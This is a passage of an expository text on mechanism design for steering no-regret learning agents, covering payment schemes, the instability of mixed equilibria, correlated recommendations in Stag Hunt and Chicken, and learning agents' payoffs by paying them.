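The designer has to be able to pay what it promises, even if it rarely does. For example, in a game with four endings, such as the Stag Hunt, played for a hundred million rounds with regret √T, the growing-cap scheme requires a bonus of 0.8 and a promise of 40, which is forty times the highest payoff in the game. The gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.02, but the bound on average payments is 1.6, more than a hunter earns from the stag. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds and a promise of 640. The simple rule works far better in a two-hunter game, and the designer can use it even though it sees only the moves made, because each action is a whole strategy. The growing cap is meant for game trees in which the moves reveal only part of the strategies.

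Promises of this size give agents a reason to collude. If the two hunters took turns hunting hare while the other collected the 40, each would average about 20 per round, compared with 1.8 for complying. An agent that minimises its own regret would not take turns, because it gives up 1.05 in each round when it hunts hare. But two agents with a common owner might, and the theorem would not apply to them.

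Large groups are a problem even when each agent rarely deviates. Under the simple rule, one deviation entitles all the other agents to compensation. If each of 1,000 agents independently deviates in one round out of a thousand, then a compliant agent sees someone else deviate in about 63% of rounds, and the designer pays it more than 1 each time. The theorem accounts for this through the factor n in ε. Two agents reach a bound of 0.18 after a million rounds, but 1,000 agents need 250 billion rounds to reach the same bound. An agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate, like one of the learners Zhang and colleagues simulated in the Stag Hunt, causes a similar cost that never goes away.

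The promise of payment must also affect how the agents learn. The regret bound assumes that agents respond to what they would have received for complying, even if they have never complied or seen the designer pay. Software that reads the payment rule can do this. An agent that learns only from its own earnings must first try the target action often enough to discover the reward, and people who have never seen anyone get paid may not believe the promise.

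Mistakes about payoffs are a different problem because the chosen outcome may not be an equilibrium. If a hare is really worth 1.1 to each hunter, all-Stag is not an equilibrium, and the designer has to pay every stag hunter at least 0.1 per round for as long as it wants them to keep hunting stag. A shrinking bonus would eventually fall below this amount, and the hunters would go back to Hare.

The horizons are realistic only for fast interactions. Bidding programs that interact once a second play a million rounds in under twelve days and a hundred million in about three years. Commuters who choose a route once a day would need more than 2,700 years to play a million. A case for steering commuters would need evidence that they adapt much faster than the worst learner the theorem allows.

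## Mixed-strategy equilibria: why learners leave them and how recommendations help

The payment rules of the previous section require a pure target, meaning one action per agent that the designer can reward every time. Some problems have no obvious pure target. If two devices transmit on the same radio channel at once, both messages are lost. If all commuters pick the faster road, it becomes slower than the other. Two cars that meet at a narrow bridge must not both go first. The agents here do best by acting differently, and often only chance distinguishes them.

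### When welfare calls for chance or for different roles

Randomizing over joint actions never raises the best achievable welfare. Expected welfare under random play is an average over joint actions, so at least one joint action does at least as well as the average. A designer who could dictate every move would choose the best joint action. Randomness is useful when the agents would not stick to that action, or when they are indistinguishable and so cannot be assigned different roles.

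*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second case with two self-driving taxis. One group wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Both taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each taxi has a permit for only one destination, the roles are obvious. If the taxis are identical and run the same program, the best that program can do is toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5.

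Emmons and colleagues prove that in any game where all agents share one payoff, the best strategy for identical agents to share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can raise the payoff by changing its strategy alone. But if that strategy is mixed, two or more agents can always raise the payoff by changing their strategies slightly in different directions, except in some degenerate games. In randomly generated games with two to five agents and two to five actions, the best shared strategy that Emmons and colleagues found was mixed in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

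The taxi problem is easy because a designer can number the taxis and send taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work. This assignment is a strict equilibrium, which the earlier payment rule can secure. Problems are harder when the agents would abandon the best division of roles, so that the best Nash equilibrium is mixed.

### Why a small drift grows

At the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, both hunters play Stag with probability 0.75. Suppose hunter 1 raises its probability to 0.76. Its partner's mix makes Stag and Hare equally good for it, so it loses nothing and has no reason to return to 0.75. But the partner now earns 0.76 on average from Stag and 0.75 from Hare, so it starts to play Stag more often. That gives hunter 1 a reason to play Stag even more often.

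Under the replicator dynamics, small departures $d_1$ and $d_2$ from 0.75 follow

$$\dot d_1 \approx \tfrac{3}{16}\, d_2, \qquad \dot d_2 \approx \tfrac{3}{16}\, d_1,$$

where 3/16 is 0.75 × 0.25. Each hunter's departure feeds on the other's and not on its own. If they depart in the same direction, both departures grow exponentially. Only departures that cancel exactly die away, and these are the starting points on the zero-area curve that leads to the mixed equilibrium.

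Multiplicative weights with the earlier step size of 0.5 behaves similarly. If both hunters start at 0.76, they reach 0.80 after twenty updates and 0.92 after forty. If they start at 0.74, they fall to 0.68 after twenty updates and 0.17 after forty.

Leaving a mixed equilibrium can raise welfare. If one of the coin-tossing taxis drifts toward going to work, the other starts to prefer going home, and they end up with separate roles and a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5. The drift is a problem only when the designer is targeting the mixed equilibrium.

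### Only strict equilibria attract

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved that this fragility holds in all but exceptional games, for a large family of learning rules known as follow-the-regularised-leader. An agent of this kind keeps a score $y$ for each action, which is the total that the action would have earned so far. It then plays the mixed strategy

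$$x_i = \arg\max_{x}\big\{\langle y_i, x\rangle - h_i(x)\big\},$$

where the penalty $h_i$ discourages it from committing to one action too early. If the penalty is negative entropy, the rule is multiplicative weights. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

An equilibrium is stable if play that starts near it stays near it, and attracting if play that starts near enough converges to it. The theorem states that under the continuous-time version of these rules, only a strict equilibrium can be both. Since strict equilibria are always pure, no mixed equilibrium is both stable and attracting, even if only one agent mixes. Earlier work had shown the converse, that every strict equilibrium is both.

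The proof tracks the scores instead of the strategies. In the Stag Hunt, let $z_1$ be the amount by which Stag's score exceeds Hare's for hunter 1. It changes at the rate $p_2 - 0.75$, where $p_2$ is the partner's probability of playing Stag. This rate does not depend on $z_1$, because an agent's own strategy does not affect what each of its actions earns. As a result, when a small patch of starting scores moves, it may stretch in one direction and narrow in another, but its area stays the same. A mixed equilibrium therefore cannot be attracting, because it would have to shrink the patch to a point. A strict equilibrium can be, because the scores never settle there. Stag's lead grows forever, and the region of scores where the hunters almost certainly play Stag is infinitely large, so the patch can move into it without losing area.

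The original theorem assumes that agents learn continuously and know exactly what every action would have earned. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) drops both assumptions. Its agents play in rounds and may see noisy payoffs or only the payoff of the action they took. Play that starts near a strict equilibrium still converges to it with a probability as close to one as desired, if the agents' step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Agents who see only that one payoff must also keep trying every action, at a slowly decreasing rate.

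Mixed equilibria fail in this setting because a hunter's two actions are equally good only on average, and in any single round one turns out better. For example, a hunter who hunts stag with probability 0.75 and updates on its partner's actual move with a step size of 0.5 will shift to 0.77 if the partner hunted stag and to 0.67 if the partner hunted hare. A smaller step size makes these jumps smaller, but Giannou and colleagues show that no step size makes the equilibrium stable.

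Noise in the payoffs can undo even the weaker stability that some mixed equilibria have. In Matching Pennies, one agent wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. With exact payoffs, follow-the-regularised-leader agents circle this point at a constant distance. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) shows that when the payoffs are subject to random shocks, play drifts outward on average, toward pure strategies. It also proves that in every game, and with any amount of such noise, each agent comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. If the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, play never converges.

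A designer who cannot hold agents at a particular mix of actions may still be able to confine them to a set of mixes. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) considers sets made up of some of each agent's actions and all mixtures of them. It shows that such a set is stable and attracting exactly when it contains every reply that does at least as well as current play. A designer could therefore use payments to make a few harmful actions unattractive and let the agents move freely among the rest. This guarantees that the agents avoid the worst outcomes, but they may not mix in the proportions the designer wants.

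### Daily play and long-run averages

The instability theorems concern agents' day-to-day strategies, so they are consistent with the earlier result that the long-run average play of no-regret learners approaches the coarse correlated equilibria. In two-agent zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, each agent's long-run frequencies of play approach equilibrium even while its daily strategy keeps circling.

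Averages are enough for some of a designer's purposes but not others. Suppose each of two radio devices transmits in half of all rounds. If they take turns, a message gets through in every round. If they both transmit in odd rounds and stay silent in even ones, no message ever gets through. The individual averages are the same in both cases, so the designer has to look at how often each combination of actions occurs. Even averages of combinations can mislead. Boone and Mertikopoulos recall a game in which agents can have negative regret at all times while playing only strictly dominated actions.

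The directness gap measures average play. For a pure target this makes little difference, because average play can only be close to a single outcome if nearly every round produces that outcome. For a mixed target it matters more, because two agents could match the equilibrium's average frequencies by switching among pure outcomes, without ever randomising. However, vanishing payments cannot get even these averages right.

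### Why vanishing payments cannot reach a mixed optimum

In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose A or B, and a third agent has no choice. The first two could be delivery firms that save money by using a street on the same evening, and the third could be the residents, who suffer when both firms come at once. The third number in each cell is the residents' payoff.

| | A | B |
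|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1, −10 | −1, −1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, −1, 0 | 1, 1, −10 |

Welfare is −8 when the firms match and −2 when they do not. The firms would not stay at a mismatch, since either would gain 2 by switching. Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria. The only other equilibrium is for both firms to toss fair coins, and its average welfare of −5 is the highest of the three.

Suppose that the firms have no regret because, in every round, they play a Nash equilibrium of the game with the announced payments, as the agents do in the trajectory-feedback proof. They choose a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Three things can happen in a round.

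- The firms match, and together they earn 2 in the game.
- The firms settle on a pure mismatch. Together they earn −2, but each must be receiving at least 2 from the designer, since it would otherwise switch.
- The payments leave no pure equilibrium, and the firms mix. At (A, A), some firm must then want to move. Say that it is firm 1, which requires a promise of more than 2 at (B, A). Firm 1 is now content at (B, A), so firm 2 must want to move from there to (B, B). Firm 2 is content at (B, B), so firm 1 must want to move on to (A, B), which again requires a promise of more than 2. Both mismatches therefore come with a large payment.

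In all three cases, the firms' joint earnings in the game plus twice the total payments is at least 2. Their joint earnings average zero at the coin-tossing equilibrium, so the designer would have to pay at least 1 per round forever to keep average play there.

The firms in this proof follow a learning rule that suits the argument, but their tendency to settle on pure equilibria is realistic. Follow-the-regularised-leader agents also tend towards the two matching outcomes, because those are the strict equilibria. The game is less typical than this behaviour. Its best equilibrium is mixed only because matching harms someone who has no action to choose.

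### Turning "follow the recommendation" into a pure strategy

The designer has no fixed action to reward, because A is the right choice for a firm only half the time. Recommendations solve this problem. Before each round, the designer tosses a separate coin for each firm and privately recommends A or B based on the result. A firm now has four pure strategies: follow the recommendation, do the opposite, always play A, or always play B. Following the recommendation is always the right strategy, so the designer can pay firms to do it.

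If the other firm follows its recommendation, all four of a firm's strategies earn zero on average, so both firms following is a pure equilibrium of this enlarged game. The payment rule for pure targets therefore applies unchanged. Its bonus breaks the tie in favor of following, and average play approaches the distribution of two fair coin tosses.

The coins are independent here, so a firm's recommendation contains no information about the other firm. Correlating them would not help. A firm that hears "A" will follow only if the other firm is at least as likely to play A as B, so in every correlated equilibrium the firms match at least half the time, and welfare cannot exceed −5. In this game, recommendations only let the designer hold agents at an equilibrium that already existed.

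The guarantee requires agents to learn in the enlarged game. Their regret must compare what they earned with what they would have earned under each fixed rule for responding to recommendations, including always following them. The theorem does not cover a program that ignores the designer's messages and keeps scores only for A and B, even if it has no regret in the ordinary sense.

#### Bayes-correlated equilibria

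In games with several moves, the designer gives each agent a recommendation whenever that agent is about to act. Zhang and colleagues let the designer see everything that has happened, including chance events hidden from the agents. A Bayes-correlated equilibrium is a recommendation policy under which it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to follow its recommendations. The concept covers mixed Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and cases in which the designer influences agents through what it reveals.

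For example, a driver can take a main road or a detour. The detour takes 30 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes on four days out of five, and 50 on the fifth, when it is blocked. Without information, the driver always takes the main road, which averages 26 minutes. Suppose the designer knows when the main road is blocked and wants to keep traffic off it for the sake of ambulances. The designer recommends the detour on all blocked days and on half of the clear ones. When the driver receives this recommendation, the main road is blocked with probability 1/3, so it would also average 30 minutes, and a tiny bonus is enough to make the detour the better choice. The driver now takes the detour on 60% of days, compared with 20% if the designer had announced every blockage.

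Zhang and colleagues show that their payment schemes can steer agents to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, at the same rates in T as for pure targets. Adding recommendations makes the game much bigger, so the designer stops giving them once two agents have disobeyed. This limits the number of endings to at most the cube of the original number. They describe this limit as very loose. If a game did reach it, a tree with 100 endings would grow to one with a million, and the number of rounds needed to bring the earlier full-feedback bound down to 0.1 would rise from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10³¹.

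The designer must also find a good policy. It can compute the best one in advance, in time that grows moderately with the size of the game tree. Or it can start with a poor policy and improve it with its own no-regret procedure while steering the agents. With full feedback, the payments, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium then all shrink like $T^{-1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of learning a policy this way in game trees where the designer sees only the moves made.

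A game with many agents is hard even to write down, since thirty agents with two actions each have over a billion joint actions. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) cites a proof by Barman and Ligett that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for general games can find even an approximate correlated equilibrium with a non-trivial welfare guarantee. Games that satisfy Roughgarden's smoothness condition are an exception.

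### Chicken, worked through

Recommendations also make better outcomes possible in the earlier game of chicken. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving earns 6q + 2(1 − q) on average and driving on earns 7q. The two payoffs are equal at q = 2/3, where each driver averages 14/3, or about 4.67. In this mixed equilibrium, the drivers crash in one round out of nine on average. Their combined payoff is about 9.33, slightly more than the 9 they get at either pure equilibrium, so learning agents again tend to leave the best Nash equilibrium.

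Suppose the designer recommends swerving to both drivers with probability x, to only the first or only the second with probability y each, and to neither with probability z. Two constraints must hold, assuming the other driver obeys.

A driver told to swerve must not prefer to drive on:

$$6x + 2y \ge 7x, \quad\text{or}\quad x \le 2y.$$

A driver told to drive on must not prefer to swerve:

$$7y \ge 6y + 2z, \quad\text{or}\quad y \ge 2z.$$

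Each driver averages 6x + 9y. Since x + 2y + z = 1, this equals 6 − 3y − 6z, so the designer wants y and z to be as small as possible. The designer can set z to zero by never recommending a crash. The first constraint then requires y to be at least 1/4. The best policy is therefore x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, and each driver averages 5.25.

| Arrangement | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Crash | Average payoff per driver |
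|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same driver always swerves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Both always swerve (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A driver told to swerve does not know whether the other driver was told the same. It believes the other was told to swerve with probability 2/3, the same as at the mixed equilibrium, so either action gives it an expected payoff of 14/3. If the designer revealed both recommendations, the driver would drive on whenever the other was going to swerve. Both drivers are willing to swerve only because the recommendations are private.

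A driver told to swerve is exactly indifferent, so the designer needs a bonus to steer learning agents to this policy. Alternatively, the designer could choose a policy with slightly lower welfare. With x = 0.48 and y = 0.26, each driver averages 5.22, and a driver told to swerve loses about 0.05 by driving on. Following the recommendations is then a strict equilibrium, so the designer can drop the bonus and pay only the compensation, as in the Stag Hunt.

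*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) defines two ratios for comparing what recommendations achieve. The mediation value is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium, here 10.5/9.33, or about 1.13. The enforcement value is the best possible welfare divided by that of the best correlated equilibrium, here 12/10.5, or about 1.14. Recommendations therefore achieve a bit less than half of the welfare gain over the best Nash equilibrium that a designer with full control could. In some games the mediation value is 1. For example, *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) notes a class of games with concave payoffs in which the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

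#### Whether people follow

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested recommendations on people who played a similar game of chicken against changing opponents. Each player earned 7 if both gave way. If only one did, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. The mixed equilibrium gives 5.4 each. The experimenters announced how they would draw the recommendations, then privately gave each player one.

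Of the four schemes compared, three were correlated equilibria, which would give each player 6.33, 6 and 4.8 respectively if both followed the recommendations. The fourth would give the most, 6.8, by telling both players to give way 80% of the time, but it was not an equilibrium because a player told to give way would do better to refuse.

Players followed recommendations more often under the first two schemes than under the other two, but they did not always follow them under any scheme. The low compliance with the 4.8 scheme is a warning for designers, because in theory it is as much an equilibrium as the others. Players seem to consider both whether a scheme benefits them overall and whether each recommendation is worth following. The experimenters paid no bonus for following recommendations, so the results do not show how much a small payment would have helped.

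### Crowds and noisy choices can stabilise a mixture

In the rounds without recommendations, Duffy and Feltovich found that play was fairly close to the mixed equilibrium. This is consistent with the instability theorems, because those theorems concern agents with fixed roles, each of whom learns against the others. Players who meet a new opponent each time resemble a single large population, in which a mixed equilibrium can describe the share of players taking each action.

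Let s be the share of a large population of drivers who swerve in the chicken game with payoffs 6, 2, 7 and 0. Swerving earns 2 − 3s more than driving on, so the share falls when it is above 2/3 and rises when it is below. With two fixed drivers, one who swerves too often gives the other a reason to swerve less, which rewards the first for swerving even more, until one settles into swerving and the other into driving on. The population behaves differently because a shift in it changes the payoffs of the same agents who shifted. Flokas and colleagues prove that an individual agent has no such feedback.

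The condition for stability is crowding, meaning that an action becomes less attractive relative to the alternatives as more of the population takes it. A large population alone is not enough. In the stag hunt, each additional stag hunter makes hunting stag more attractive, so the equilibrium at 75% stag is as unstable in a large population as it is with two players.

Crowding also explains how commuters can spread over two roads without randomizing. Suppose 1,000 drivers use two identical roads, and each road takes one minute per 100 drivers on it. With 500 on each, everyone travels for 5 minutes, and anyone who switches travels for 5.01. This is a strict equilibrium in which every driver has a fixed road, so it agrees with the theorem. However, switching adds only 0.01 minutes, and drivers with noisy experience may take a long time to notice the difference.

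A stable share can be inefficient. In the population of drivers, average payoffs would be highest if everybody swerved, but the share who swerve settles at 2/3. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) studies people deciding whether to go to a bar that can become too crowded. If a full bar is worse than staying home, the best Nash equilibrium leaves people who go out exactly as well off on average as those who stay home, so crowding cancels the whole benefit of the bar. Recommendations can improve on this for some cost curves but not for others. A designer can also move the stable share with a tax, as later sections on tolls describe.

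A related form of stability arises when agents choose amounts instead of discrete actions. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) considers firms that set production quantities and bidders who divide a resource in proportion to their bids. These games are strongly monotone, meaning roughly that the agents' incentives push them back toward equilibrium from every direction. Noisy learning then keeps play in a region around the equilibrium, whereas in games like Matching Pennies the same kind of noise drives play away from it.

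Two agents with fixed roles can also hold a mixture if their choices are noisy enough. Suppose a driver whose opponent swerves with probability q gradually adjusts its own probability of swerving toward

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(2-3q)/\lambda\big)},$$

where λ measures the noise. This is the logit formula, which also appears in multiplicative weights, but there it applies to scores that accumulate over the whole past. A small advantage that persists eventually produces a large score and a nearly pure strategy. Here the driver responds only to the current advantage, so a small advantage has only a small effect.

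If both drivers behave this way and both swerve with probability p at the resting point, that point is stable when 3p(1 − p) is less than λ. With λ = 0.5 the noise is too weak, and the drivers still separate into fixed roles. With λ = 1 they settle at a probability of about 0.57, below the equilibrium value of 2/3, so they crash more often and each earns 4.16 instead of 4.67. Noise can distort the Stag Hunt even more. With λ = 0.3, at the only resting point, both hunters play Stag about 10% of the time. This point is stable, but its welfare is 1.37, lower than if they had always hunted hare. A designer who tunes the rules from observed mixed play therefore has to allow for the mixture not being an equilibrium of the game.

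## Finding out what the agents want by paying them

The payment rules so far work only if the designer knows the agents' payoffs. Often it does not, and watching the agents may not be enough to learn them. If two hunters always hunt hare, the designer can infer that each prefers a hare to hunting stag alone, but not by how much, nor what either would do if its partner hunted stag. A designer who can pay can also change what an action earns and observe how the agents react.

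Zhang, Chen and colleagues study a version of this problem in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each agent's regret over T rounds is at most C√T for some constant C. The designer wants to know how much each agent would gain or lose by switching from one action to another, given what everyone else does. The designer can infer only these differences from the agents' behaviour, not total welfare, so it must know its own objective from another source.

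### Why raising a payment until behaviour switches fails

Suppose a single agent chooses between A and B, and A is worth 0.3 more to it. The obvious experiment is to pay the agent for choosing B, raise the payment in small steps, and note when it switches. An agent that always picked the currently better action would switch at 0.3.

By contrast, an agent that uses multiplicative weights compares what each action would have earned over all past rounds. In the table, the designer keeps each payment in place for 100 rounds.

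| Payment for B | Change in A's lead | A's total lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | +20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | +10 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.4 | −10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | −20 | 30 |
| 0.6 | −30 | 0 |

The agent is ready to switch only after the rounds at 0.6, so the designer would overestimate the difference by a factor of two. Longer steps do not help, because they lengthen the history in the same proportion. Lowering the payment from 1 in the same steps is even worse. After 100 rounds with no payment, B would still lead by 220, and the agent would need more than 700 further unpaid rounds to return to A.

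The preferences of other no-regret learners can be even harder to infer, because regret can be negative. Suppose the designer's payments make A better by 1 for 500 rounds and then B better by 1 for 500 rounds, and the agent always picks the better action. It has earned 500 more than either action alone would have, so its regret is −500. If A then becomes better by 1 again, the agent can play B for the next 500 rounds without its regret rising above zero. A designer who relied on those rounds would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B at those payments.

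### Using the average payment instead

Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve this by treating the experiment as a zero-sum game in which the designer tries to hold down the agent's total earnings. The designer offers a payment between 0 and 2 for every action, and the payments always average 1 across actions. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions that the agent favoured and raises the others. If $p^t$ is the list of payments, $x^t$ the agent's mixed strategy and m the number of actions, the rule is

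$$p^{t+1} = \Pi\big[p^t - \eta\, x^t\big], \qquad \eta = \sqrt{m/T},$$

where Π picks the closest permitted list of payments. The designer can follow this rule without knowing any payoffs.

Only one list of payments leaves the agent nothing to exploit. It offsets the payoff differences so that every action earns the same, which in the example means paying 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. The payments may not settle on this list, but their average over the whole run approaches it.

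Suppose the run lasts 10,000 rounds and the agent uses multiplicative weights with the step size tuned to that horizon. Both payments start at 1. The agent shifts towards A, so the designer moves money from A to B. After about 200 rounds, B's payment exceeds A's by 0.3, the correct difference, but A is still ahead in the agent's totals, so the designer overshoots. The difference reaches about 0.6 after 400 rounds, when B has caught up. The agent then shifts towards B, and the difference falls to around zero by round 800. It keeps swinging, and the swings slowly widen to between about −0.1 and 0.7 by the end. The average difference over the run is within about 0.005 of 0.3, because the agent's inertia, which ruined the first experiment, now causes errors in both directions that nearly cancel.

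The method works for every no-regret learner. Payoffs can be shifted to average zero across the agent's actions. If the designer had always used the payments that offset these payoffs, the agent would have earned exactly 1 per round. The designer's rule is a no-regret procedure, so the agent cannot have averaged much more than 1. Since the agent's regret is also small, no single action would have earned it much more than 1 either. But the sum of an action's payoff and its average payment has a mean of exactly 1 across the actions, so if no sum is far above 1, none can be far below it. The average payments must therefore nearly offset the payoffs.

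This argument requires only an upper limit on the agent's regret, so it still holds when regret is negative. With two actions and regret of at most √T, the error in the difference is at most 5/√T, which is 0.05 after 10,000 rounds. With m actions, learning every difference to within ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds.

### Signals that hold the other agents still

With several agents, the value of an action depends on what the others do, so the designer has to hold the others' behaviour constant while it measures one agent's payoffs. It does this by sending private signals. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter receives one of three signals. The signals "Stag" and "Hare" each come with a payment of 2 for playing the named action, which outweighs any payoff in the game. The third signal goes to the hunter whose payoffs the designer is measuring.

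While hunter 2 hunts stag as instructed, hunter 1's average payments approach 0.875 for Stag and 1.125 for Hare, so Stag is worth 0.25 more to hunter 1 than Hare. While hunter 2 hunts hare, the payments approach 1.375 for Stag and 0.625 for Hare, so Stag is worth 0.75 less. Two more phases measure the same differences for hunter 2.

The signals also separate an agent's present learning from its past. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that regret stays below C√T for each signal separately. A hunter that followed changing instructions for a long time may have done far better than any fixed action, giving it a large negative regret. If the bound applied only to all rounds together, the hunter could then behave arbitrarily for a long time in its own measuring phase without exceeding it. An agent receives the same signal in all of its own measuring phases, so some negative regret could still carry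 over from one to the next. The proof handles this by bounding the running total of the errors after every phase, which also bounds the error in each phase.

The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of joint actions, and grows like 1/ε². No method can improve much on the dependence on ε, because an agent could act as though its payoffs differed from their true values by up to C/(2√T) and still keep its regret below C√T. The designer therefore needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. With n agents, it also needs at least on the order of nM log(1/ε)/log M rounds, because there are roughly nM numbers to learn and each round may reveal only one joint action. M doubles with every additional two-action agent, so learning the payoffs of a large group is impractical unless the payoffs have some simpler structure.

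Measurement is expensive too. In the Stag Hunt, the instructed hunter collects 2 per round and the other about 1, together more than the hunters could ever earn from the stag. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that high costs are sometimes unavoidable by adding an agent whose favourite action reduces everyone else's payoff to zero, whatever the others do. The designer learns nothing about the others unless it pays this agent 1 every round to choose something else. Learning by paying therefore makes sense only if the interaction will last much longer than the measurements.

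### Correlated equilibrium with payments

A designer that doesn't initially know the agents' payoffs cannot specify its target equilibrium in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead give the designer an objective $U_0(a)$ for each joint action $a$ and let it maximise the average of $U_0$ minus what it pays. Payments no longer have to shrink to zero if they raise $U_0$ by more than the amount paid.

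A correlated equilibrium with payments consists of a distribution μ over joint recommendations and a promise $P_i(s,a)$ to each agent, which may depend on everyone's recommendations s and actions a. Every agent must prefer to follow its recommendation after seeing it, with the promised payments included. The value to the designer is

$$F(\mu,P) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[U_0(a) - \sum_i P_i(a,a)\Big],$$

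and F* is the highest value that any such equilibrium achieves. When the designer pays nothing for compliant play, these are exactly the ordinary correlated equilibria. If the payoffs are known, linear programming finds the best one in time polynomial in M.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with welfare as the objective, mutual defection yields 2 without payments. Mutual cooperation yields 6 but requires paying each agent 2, which also leaves 2. The best scheme tosses a coin and recommends cooperation to one agent and defection to the other, which yields welfare of 5. The defector needs no payment, and the cooperator must be paid the 1 it gives up by not defecting, so F* is 5 − 1 = 4.

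That answer depends on how much weight the designer gives to payments. If it treats them as transfers and gives them no weight, mutual cooperation is best. The lopsided scheme is better if the designer counts each unit paid as a loss of more than a third of a unit of welfare.

Promised payments sometimes have to depend on the recommendation as well as the action. In one of the paper's examples, agent 2 wants to match agent 1's choice of X or Y, agent 1 wants to differ, and the designer must never let both choose X. The designer recommends the other three outcomes equally often and pays agent 2 one unit for choosing X when told to, which costs 1/3 per round on average. A payment for X that ignored the recommendation would also tempt agent 2 to choose X when told Y, and preventing that would cost more.

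Two theorems show that F* is the right benchmark. The first shows that against some no-regret learners, no designer can average more than F*, apart from an amount that vanishes as T grows, even if it knows all the payoffs. These learners meet a stricter standard than usual, since they would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Their average play and the payments together form an approximate correlated equilibrium with payments, whose value cannot be much above that of the best exact one. This limit is a worst case, and earlier work on games without payments found that some simpler learners are easier to exploit.

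Second, a designer that does not know the payoffs at the start can come within a constant times $T^{-1/4}$ of F*. It measures the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium of the estimated game and steers the agents to it. On top of the promised payments, it pays 2ε to cover measurement errors, plus a small bonus for compliance. An agent that complies when others do not receives 2. The loss from measuring shrinks at least as fast as the loss from steering, so the exponent is the same as for the simple payment rule in a known game. Not knowing the payoffs raises only the constant, which is polynomial in M.

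### Learning and steering from the moves alone

These results cover games with a single simultaneous move. Yorulmaz and Başar extended the approach to game trees in which the designer has only trajectory feedback, the case that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. They showed that such a designer can find the best equilibrium while steering, at least for extensive-form correlated equilibria, if the agents learn separately in each context. A context is a label that an agent sees before it plays. The agent keeps a separate learning state for each label, updates it only in rounds with that label, and starts afresh when a new label appears.

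With fresh contexts, searching for the switching payment works after all. For the agent that values A at 0.3 more than B, the designer starts with a bracket from 0 to 1 and tests two payments for B, 0.25 and 0.75, each under a new label. If C is 1, each test lasts 256 rounds. If the agent plays B at least three quarters of the time, the payment was high enough, apart from a small margin of error. If it plays B at most a quarter of the time, the payment was too low. Anything in between is inconclusive, which can happen only when the payment is within 0.25 of the true difference. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one test is always conclusive. The bracket then shrinks to at most 5/6 of its width, and the designer repeats the procedure with longer tests.

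For one agent, the total number of rounds grows like mC²/ε², compared with a term in m³ for the zero-sum method, but the constants are larger. Learning the difference to within 0.05 may take 168,000 rounds for each action tested, whereas the zero-sum method guaranteed that accuracy after 10,000. For several agents, the bound is of order Mn³C²/ε². In the Stag Hunt with C equal to 1, the bound for the same accuracy is about 78 million rounds, or two and a half years at one round per second.

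In game trees, the designer cannot see what the other agents would have done off the path of play, but an agent's regret depends on it. The designer therefore promises the tested agent more whenever another agent deviates, so that no alternative strategy can look worse merely because others deviated there. Play may also seldom reach the decision the designer wants to test, and a decision that comes up in 1% of rounds raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. The number of separate tests can also grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

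Yorulmaz and Başar's full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, mixes three activities:

- **Learn.** About $T^{3/4}$ of the T rounds are for payment tests, or 32,000 out of a million. Whenever the designer has a full set of estimates, it starts again with twice the precision.
- **Compute.** In every round, one procedure adjusts the recommendations to raise the designer's objective, while another looks for the disobedience that would profit the agents most under the latest estimates. The first procedure pays a penalty for any such profit.
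- **Steer.** In the remaining rounds, the designer draws recommendations from the average of all its policies so far. It pays by the earlier rule for trajectory feedback, with a bonus of $T^{-1/8}$ and compensation of $8nT^{1/8}$.

With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$. The rates for the directness gap and average payments are the same as in a known game. The $T^{-1/4}$ rate is better than the $T^{-1/6}$ that Zhang, Farina and colleagues obtained when the designer sees full strategies, although their agents did not have to separate contexts in this way. The promised payments are again large. For two agents and a million rounds, the bonus is 0.18 and the compensation is 90, in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

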